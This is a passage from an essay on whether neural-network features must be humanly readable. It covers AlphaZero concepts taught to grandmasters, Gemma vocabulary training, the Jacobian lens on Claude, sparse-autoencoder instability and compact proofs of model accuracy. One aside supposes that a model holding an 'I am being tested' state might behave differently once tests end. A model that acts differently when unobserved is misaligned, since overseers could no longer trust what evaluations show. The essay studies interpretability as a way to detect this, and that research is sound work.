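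Schut and colleagues filtered the directions found in this way, because most were not worth showing to a grandmaster. They first tested whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as the pupil. They trained it on positions in which the concept was strongly present, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions more often than a pupil trained on random positions. The great majority of concepts failed this test. The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from games between strong human players. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in the human games.

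Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had won some kind of world championship title, according to Hewitt and colleagues. They first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions as examples, without names or definitions for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

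Each player solved only about a dozen puzzles in a round, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group. A player who saw AlphaZero give up a piece for long-term pressure several times might have become more willing to consider such moves in general, without learning any particular concept. Hewitt and colleagues describe the concepts as "alien, but learnable", which seems a reasonable reading of the result but a confident one given that only four people were tested.

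The filters also limit what we can learn from the study about unlearnable concepts. Schut and colleagues kept only directions that a weaker network could learn from examples, and taught them to the people most likely to understand them. Some of the rejected directions were probably noise. Others might have mattered to AlphaZero's play but been too hard to teach, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

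### Inventing words for machine concepts

If people can learn a machine's concept, they will want a name for it. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. When researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". A familiar label like this encourages researchers to stop looking for differences between the machine's concept and the human one. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet discovered.

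Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would have trouble forming words like "houseboat". A good new word also needs a convenient level of detail, because a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little.

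They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary, put the word into otherwise normal prompts, and collected pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. They then adjusted the list of numbers that represents the new word to make the better response more likely. Nothing else in the model changed, so prompts without the new word produce the same results as before.

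One new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits in the test when the request used "ensure", but many more of its responses did with the new word.

Another new word stood for variety. To test it, the researchers asked Gemma to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9 repeatedly. Someone guessing at random has a 69% chance of hitting the number within 10 tries. Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so its chance is only about 20% even after 100 tries, close to the 2 in 9 expected if it only ever said those two numbers. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied and sharply raised its chance of success.

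These two experiments taught the model human concepts, length and variety, so they don't show people learning anything. A third experiment went in the other direction, by training a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained the word on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave one in effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe, although they had never trained it on the negative phrase. Refusals were often the responses that it scored lowest. Over 50 samples of each, the average score was 3.8 for "good" and 3.2 for "not good", so the word had the intended effect, but a modest one.

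A person can get results with a word without understanding it. A tourist who can't read a menu can order number 42 every night and get the same dish. She can even combine the number with other words, as in "42, but without onions", and still not know what is in it. Hewitt and colleagues themselves distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. A better test would be to show people new responses from Gemma and ask which ones Gemma would score highly. The grandmasters and the ophthalmologists had to pass this kind of test, on cases they had not seen before.

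The new words also don't show how the model represents what they refer to. Each word is a new input that changes the model's behaviour, but the training doesn't identify which internal states respond to it. A researcher may therefore know how to produce a concept's effects without knowing which internal states represent the concept.

### Shared, learnable and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts people already have from those they could learn. They write C_M for the set of concepts a machine can use and C_H for the set people have now. Concepts in C_M but not in C_H are new to people, and some may become understandable with effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest, which they call alien concepts, are important to the machine's computation but can't be translated into terms people could understand. If the chess study is right, AlphaZero's concepts were outside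 C_H when the study began but were not alien.

Requiring representations to be readable now would exclude everything outside C_H. Requiring only that people be able to learn them would exclude just alien concepts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope there are few or none of these, a hope they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

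They present the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. They claim that interpretability research depends on it, because researchers could make little progress if most of a model's important concepts were alien. That may well be right, but it doesn't make the principle more likely to be true. The strong form also applies only to systems "within some explanatory complexity class", which nobody has yet defined. Until someone does, a defender of the principle could dismiss any apparent counterexample by saying that the system belongs to a different class.

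Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that minds above a certain level may be able to understand one another, just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. But imitating something doesn't require understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could do all of AlphaZero's calculations by hand and arrive at its moves without any idea why they were good.

Another reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts. Ronge and colleagues note that it conflicts with a warning by Bereska and Gavves, who see no principled reason why language models' features should be interpretable and think they may become less so as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself. They accept that it may have seemed to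 narrow while machines were catching up with people, but expect it to widen once machines can do things that people can't.

### Could there be concepts nobody could ever learn?

Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a completely alien set of concepts makes no sense. He considered the claim that other creatures might think in a language we could never translate. To have any reason to call their noises a language, we would need to know something about what they meant, and finding that out is already a form of translation. If every attempt at translation failed, we would have just as much reason to conclude that the noises weren't speech.

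Davidson used a related argument against partial failure of translation, based on his assumption that speakers are mostly right. Suppose we can translate nearly everything a group of people say, but have trouble with one word. They may have a concept we lack, or have our concept and some strange opinions about it. Davidson thought the evidence would never force us to choose the first explanation.

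Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this makes reality depend too much on what we can think. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could speak and reason about many things but could never understand general relativity. If they were the only people in the world, the theory would still be true, and any of them who argued that there could be no truths beyond their understanding would be wrong. Nagel thought we might be in a similar position relative to some possible minds.

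Nagel's example is convincing about what is possible, but it doesn't show that any actual network has concepts of this kind. Davidson's argument is harder to apply to networks than to speakers. With an unknown language, translation may be our only way to learn what concepts its speakers have. With a network, we can also change its activations, train a second network on the same patterns and check whether its answers are correct. Without translating anything, Ilyas and colleagues established that invisible patterns carried information about ships. Similarly, if someone left Nagel's nine-year-olds a table that always predicted eclipses correctly, the children would have good evidence that whoever made it knew something they didn't.

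A follower of Davidson could answer that all this shows only that a network is sensitive to something, since only a speaker with beliefs can have concepts. In that demanding sense of "concept", networks may have no alien concepts, but they will have few human ones either. We could still ask the Harding-style question of whether a state carries information that the network uses, and Davidson's argument doesn't show that people must be able to understand every such state.

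### What a language model is ready to say

Language models are a special case because they learn from human words and answer in them. A model's vocabulary might therefore help show which of its internal states people can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched Claude models for internal states that the models were ready to put into words, whether or not they did.

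Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the words the model may produce, now or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages. Averaging matters because a change can make a word more likely for reasons peculiar to one text. Suppose strengthening one direction by a small fixed amount raises the score for "spider" by 4 in half of all contexts and leaves it unchanged in the others. The average is 2, so the lens connects the direction with "spider". If strengthening another direction raises the score by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the others, the average is 0 and the lens does not connect that direction with the word.

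In symbols, the lens gives each word in the vocabulary a score from

W · norm(J h),

where h is the list of activations, J is the table of average effects on the model's last layer, norm rescales the result, and W holds the weights that the model uses to score words. Each word thus gets its own direction in each layer. The researchers use the name J-space for the activations that they can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

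The lens often shows steps that don't appear in the model's output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

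The J-space is a small part of what the model represents, never accounting for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that typically only 6–7% of the variation in the model's full representation of a concept, such as a sport, lay in the J-space. But that small part had more influence than the rest on which concept the model reported. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainder instead, with both changes scaled to the same size, this happened on 5% of trials.

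Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that, in the weak form of explanatory optimism, "most" of a network's behaviour might be measured by the share of variation that people can explain. By that measure, someone who understood the whole J-space would understand less than a tenth of the activations, yet would understand most of what the model uses to name a concept. A tenth that people can't understand could be just as important, so the share of variation is a poor measure of how much we understand.

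### What stays outside the words

Much of what the model does well doesn't depend on the J-space. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

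They also returned to the character count that the model uses to decide when to start a new line. While the model was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the line ended. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 places in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently kept the count in a form it could not report, and converted it to a reportable form when asked for it.

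To see what the model could do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. The model still did well at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken step fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the removal, and it became much worse at translating and writing sonnets. Anthropic writes in its summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That seems too strong, because the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

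People can understand some of what lies outside the J-space. The character count is outside it during normal writing, for example, and people can easily describe the count. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features lying mostly outside the J-space largely concerned grammar and other low-level bookkeeping. A model may thus be unable to report a state that a researcher can read. The converse may hold too, but this method could hardly show it, because the lens outputs only words from a human vocabulary.

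The lens may also miss some concepts because each of its directions belongs to one token. Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately. A concept with no word might appear weakly across many tokens or not at all. In some layers, the model's own weights amplified certain autoencoder features more strongly than the lens's directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens captures the relevant states only partly. They also found readouts that made no sense to them, which could be noise, concepts without a one-token name, or "genuine content we are failing to recognize".

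Still, the study gives the best reason so far to expect that a language model's unspoken reasoning will often be readable. The researchers' explanation is that such a model can act only by producing words, so keeping intermediate results in a form close to words is convenient. They predict that a model able to generate images as well might develop a visual counterpart. AlphaZero outputs chess moves and AlphaFold outputs protein shapes, so this explanation gives no reason to expect their intermediate results to match existing words.

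## Does the standard depend on whom the explanation is for?

Suppose researchers worked out which internal states AlphaFold uses to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and how each state leads to the next, but had no words for what most of the states represent. Philosophers of science would disagree about whether the researchers had explained the network, because they disagree about what an explanation is.

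### Causes and accounts of causes

Suppose a footbridge collapses because a bolt has rusted through. On the ontic view, which Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver defended, the explanation is the rusted bolt and the chain of causes that led from it to the collapse. An engineer's report only describes the explanation, which would exist even if nobody had investigated. On the epistemic view, which William Bechtel defended, explaining is something people do, so there is no explanation until somebody has an account of the bolt that lets them understand why the bridge fell.

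The ontic view does not support the requirement that features be readable. If the explanation of AlphaFold's output is the causal structure that produced it, a state that nobody can describe is as much a part of the explanation as any other. On the epistemic view, somebody has to understand the explanation, and a person who can't tell what any of its parts stands for may not understand it.

Even then, the person has to understand the whole account, but may not need a label for each part, as with the formula for modular addition. The epistemic view also doesn't specify who has to understand the account. A biochemist, a software engineer and a patient would need different accounts, so a feature might be readable to one of them and not to the others.

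Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, build the audience into a mathematical definition. A model m is interpretable to a user h, through a translation τ, if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. Take a model that receives pictures of the digits 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the digit is even. Given a picture of a 0, we can run the model and translate its output as "even". We can also translate the input as "not a one" and work out for ourselves that the digit is even. The model is interpretable to us if the two routes always agree. Someone who read only Latin would need a different translation, with "unum" in place of "one". Since the routes may agree on some inputs and not on others, Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

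### A definition that leaves out the reader

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the ontic side. In their definition, an explanation of a network belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions: it has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network alone. A language model only gives probabilities for the next token, whereas a chatbot is a larger system that includes software to pick the tokens and perhaps run searches. Reading the reasoning a chatbot writes before it answers is a way to explain that larger system, so it doesn't count as a model-level explanation. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations that use helpful idealisations, such as work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues that relies on a hypothetical measure of circuit efficiency.

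A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and temperature. It also excludes statements of purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", and appeals to general laws. An explanation is falsifiable if some observation could show it is wrong.

None of these conditions mentions a reader, so the account of AlphaFold could meet all four. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and on what the interpreter wants to do with it. They think of an explanation as a compression of the facts that helps someone understand them. A zip file of a document wouldn't count, because it is shorter than the document but doesn't help anyone understand it.

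The two positions are compatible because the definition determines which explanations count as mechanistic, while the audience helps determine which of those are good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi posit an "ur-explanation" that underlies all written explanations of a network. It is an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned, and they argue that each network has only one. Written explanations can match it more or less closely, and they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision.

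They add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. For instance, the clock formula is good enough for a pizza network if we only want to know which answer gets the highest score, but not if we want to know how the network adds.

Readability can therefore make an explanation better for certain people, but a state doesn't have to be readable to be part of the mechanism. The definition also doesn't ensure that people will be able to understand the mechanisms it covers, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need explanatory optimism as a separate conjecture.

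### One set of parts or many

If a network's causal structure doesn't depend on us, we might expect it to have one correct set of parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", meaning into its natural parts. Many researchers have hoped that these parts would turn out to be features and that someone could list them all. With a complete list, they could try to prove that a model will never lie, by showing that no feature or combination of features would lead it to. An incomplete list wouldn't be enough, because a missing feature might lead the model to lie.

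*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the assumption that there must be one true way to divide a system into parts. A neuron's firing can be a single step in an account of a reflex, but a whole mechanism in an account of the neuron, where channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Both mechanisms are real, and neither account is more mechanistic than the other. The paper recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models that divide the same system differently for different aims. Someone who wants to control a language model's output may need to divide the model into different parts than someone who wants to detect deception.

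Pluralists can therefore accept the ontic view. They deny only that the causal structure comes with a single correct level of description.

Feature splitting gives some support to pluralism. In a small sparse autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing any data as ordinary characters. A larger autoencoder had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues studied this kind of change systematically, mainly using eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on GPT-2. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its features are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into simpler ones.

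The smaller sets were incomplete. When Leask and colleagues added certain features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, the smaller one reproduced GPT-2's activations more accurately. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure".

The larger sets had a different fault, which arises because training penalises the total strength of an autoencoder's active features. Suppose a network represents *blue* as (1, 0) and *square* as (0, 1), so that a blue square gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with separate features for colours and shapes needs the "blue" and "square" features at strength 1 each, a total of 2. An autoencoder with a "blue square" feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only that feature, at strength 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even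 though the network represents colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a large autoencoder may learn nine combinations instead of the six basic features.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that a first one had found. The second had only 2,304 directions and used about four to rebuild each original. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. It split a feature for rugby into sports, Ireland and words beginning with R. Given only descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, which means many features may contain something that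 the second set lacks.

The features "Einstein" and "famous people" are both easy to read, as are "base64" and "digits in base64". We therefore can't use readability to decide which set of features is the right one. If a researcher stopped at the first readable set, their choice would depend on the size of autoencoder they happened to train.

### The same data, different features

Chance also affects which features an autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the paired features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the directions that detect the feature and in the directions that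 rebuild the activations. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of them. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given one appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in more of the autoencoders tended to have more accurate labels, but some of the unshared ones were also easy to read. One was active on "the" and other common words in legal and formal language, and its label scored 0.91 in a detection test. The closest match in the other autoencoder was a feature for punctuation and short connecting words, whose label scored 0.46. A researcher who had trained the autoencoder from a different random starting point might never have seen the legal feature, even though the language model was the same.

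The instability depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU autoencoders than between those of a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of features active. Earlier work with smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it, which counts against the hope that larger autoencoders will eventually converge on the true list of features.

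There may still be a true list of features. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data that had such a list, and most recovered less than a tenth of it. When two autoencoders find different features in a language model, both may have failed to find the true ones.

Autoencoders may also differ less than the figures suggest. Hu and colleagues cite recent evidence that individual features can vary between autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. Suppose that one autoencoder finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). No direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the second, so by Paulo and Belrose's rule the two share no features, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. If the network's computation depends on that space rather than on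 particular directions within it, the choice of directions may be ours.

Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes of autoencoder and pick the one that suits the task. Others are still looking for basic units, as in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Finding autoencoders that perform alike won't be enough to identify such units, because functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that features are reproducible, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

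For now, pluralism seems the better working policy, since there is no good reason to regard any existing list of features as the true one. But if there are many legitimate sets of features, nobody can go through "all" of them to show that a model will never lie, and researchers who want that kind of guarantee will need another method.

### What people want to do with an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other goals. Under this definition, whether a feature has to be readable depends on the goal.

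Prediction does not require readable features. A computer can apply Nanda and colleagues' formula for someone who does not know what a cosine is. But the prediction itself has to be readable. If we want to know whether a model will give dangerous advice, somebody has to be able to recognise dangerous advice. Readable features can still help with situations unlike any in the data. If researchers knew that a state represented *I am being tested*, they could guess that the model might behave differently once the tests were over. They could not learn this from a formula fitted to its behaviour in tests.

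People can also change a system's behaviour without understanding why the change works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Engineers could likewise use a direction that reliably made a model more cautious without knowing what it represented, but they would need to know its side effects. A label may help them find those effects, but it can also mislead them. For example, someone who turned down the "references to coffee" feature in Llama 3.1 to stop the model from recommending coffee would also have changed how it wrote about funerals.

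The standard is different for scientific discovery, which Hu and colleagues divide into two kinds. If researchers want to know how a network works, an account of what each state does may be enough. If they want to use the network to learn about proteins or eyes, the mechanism they find is only a source of hypotheses, because the network may not work the same way as the thing it was trained to predict. Other scientists must be able to test those hypotheses with new measurements, preferably without using the network, so they need a statement about the world that specifies what to measure.

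For this purpose, that statement can use new concepts, as long as people can learn them. Familiar words were enough for the ophthalmologists, but a biochemist might need a new term for AlphaFold's hypothetical structure, with instructions for recognising it. If researchers accepted only features that they could already read, they would discard the discoveries they could learn the most from.

The strongest case for readable content comes from people affected by a network's decisions. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans and rejects Ana's application. If the bank tells her that her debts were more than 40% of her income, she can check the figure, challenge the rule or pay off a debt. She can't do anything with the information that feature 20,417 had an activation of 3.2, even if it is true and the bank has tested it by intervention.

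The reason also has to be the real one. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision could be worse than none, because Ana would spend her time disputing the wrong thing. If the network relied on a state that nobody can explain in terms she could understand, the bank can't give her a reason that is both accurate and readable to her. That may be a good argument against using the network for loans, but it wouldn't show that the state had no content.

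The bank might explain the refusal without mentioning features, by telling Ana that she would have got the loan if her debts had been £2,000 lower. This would help her decide what to do next, but it wouldn't tell her whether the network had inferred her religion from her address and rated her a higher risk because of it. An explanation of the network alone would also be incomplete, because the network may only estimate the chance that she will fail to repay, while other software turns down everyone whose estimate is above 5%. That threshold is part of the reason for her refusal, but it falls outside mechanistic interpretability as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it.

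### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A mathematical proof can give a guarantee that a list of features can't yet provide, and the proof is valid even if nobody reads the features. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then looked for proofs that a network's accuracy was at least some figure, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needed to carry it out.

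The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The result is exact, but anything like a language model would have far too many possible inputs for this method.

Shorter proofs rely on the mechanism. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer and then copies what it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The structure of these networks also means that many inputs don't need separate checks. For example, if the network is right on all the inputs that combine 50 and 30 with 12s and all those that combine them with 7s, it must also be right on 12, 7, 50, 30.

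| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing about the mechanism | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Medium | The separate routes through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | The whole account of attending and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The medium proof is about four million times shorter than the longest one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The short proof gives a much weaker guarantee. The network's actual accuracy is still 99.9%, but Gross and colleagues couldn't rule out an accuracy as low as 70% without doing more calculation.

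The guarantee falls because a proof must allow for the worst case of anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a network's score for an answer includes 100 small leftover amounts, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 in size. If they all had the same sign, it would be 10. When the right answer leads by 5, the leftovers almost never change the result, but a proof that doesn't explain why they cancel must allow for 10, so it fails. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks, and suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation that people could understand.

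Knowing more about the mechanism can improve the guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. The first is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and the second is close to 0 when y = 0 and close to 10 when y = 1. If we add the lowest values of the two parts, we get a minimum of about 0, which would require y to be both 0 and 1. If we know that the second part depends almost entirely on y, we can add the parts before finding the minimum, which shows that the score is always about 10. This step doubles the short proof's guarantee from 34.9% while keeping the proof about the same length.

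Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found that those that left less of the network unexplained tended to be shorter. Certain proofs of similar length usually guaranteed more when the network fitted the simplified account more closely. The researchers could therefore grade an explanation by how short a proof it allowed and how much that proof guaranteed, without asking whether the explanation made sense to anyone.

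Gross and colleagues still got their proofs by studying the networks and forming an account of them that they understood. They also had to state the property they were proving. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has a definition of "never lies" precise enough to put in a theorem. With a proof, therefore, the property we want the network to have must be readable, rather than its internal states.

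The networks were also very simple, with one layer and no ReLU neurons, and the proofs didn't lead to any major new insight into how the networks worked. Yip and colleagues later dealt with ReLU neurons in their proof about the pizza networks, though only for modular addition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes up the related problem of automatically finding circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) with provable guarantees. No one has yet proved anything comparable about a large language model's general behaviour.

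### Explanations that only a machine can follow

A proof that a computer carries out could eventually become too complicated for any person to follow, and so could other explanations if AI systems produced them for one another. Under Barbiero and colleagues' definition, the user h is just a function, so a network could be interpretable only to another network.

Much of the evidence about labels already relies on machines as readers. GPT-4o-mini matched Einstein's pieces to the right feature, and language models scored Paulo and Belrose's labels. This usually does little harm, because the labels are in English and a person can check a sample. If the descriptions were lists of numbers that only another model could use, they might score just as high, but no person could check what they meant.

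On the ontic view, such a description could still be a correct account of the mechanism. On the epistemic view, it might explain the network to the second machine, if that machine can understand anything, but not to us. We would know only that the machine had an explanation.

That knowledge can be worth having, though it resembles what we know when we can't see inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such a network to an oracle. We may have good reason to believe an oracle, such as its record of being right, but that reason doesn't come from the content of an explanation. If a second machine classifies the first as safe for reasons we can't follow, the second machine is also an oracle, and we are relying on its record instead of the first's.

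A formal proof is better than an oracle's word because it may be possible to check every step with a short program that people can inspect and understand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof covered nearly 2,000 cases, far more than most mathematicians would check by hand. Most came to accept the theorem, but some complained that the proof didn't help them see why it was true. Similarly, a machine could prove that a network is safe without helping us see why. The proof might be enough for an engineer deciding whether to release the network, but it would give Ana no reason she could challenge.

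People often rely on explanations that they can't follow themselves. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each part has someone who understands it and can answer questions about it. If only machines could follow an explanation, there might be parts of it that no person understood. People might still be able to learn some of those parts from a machine, as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's games.
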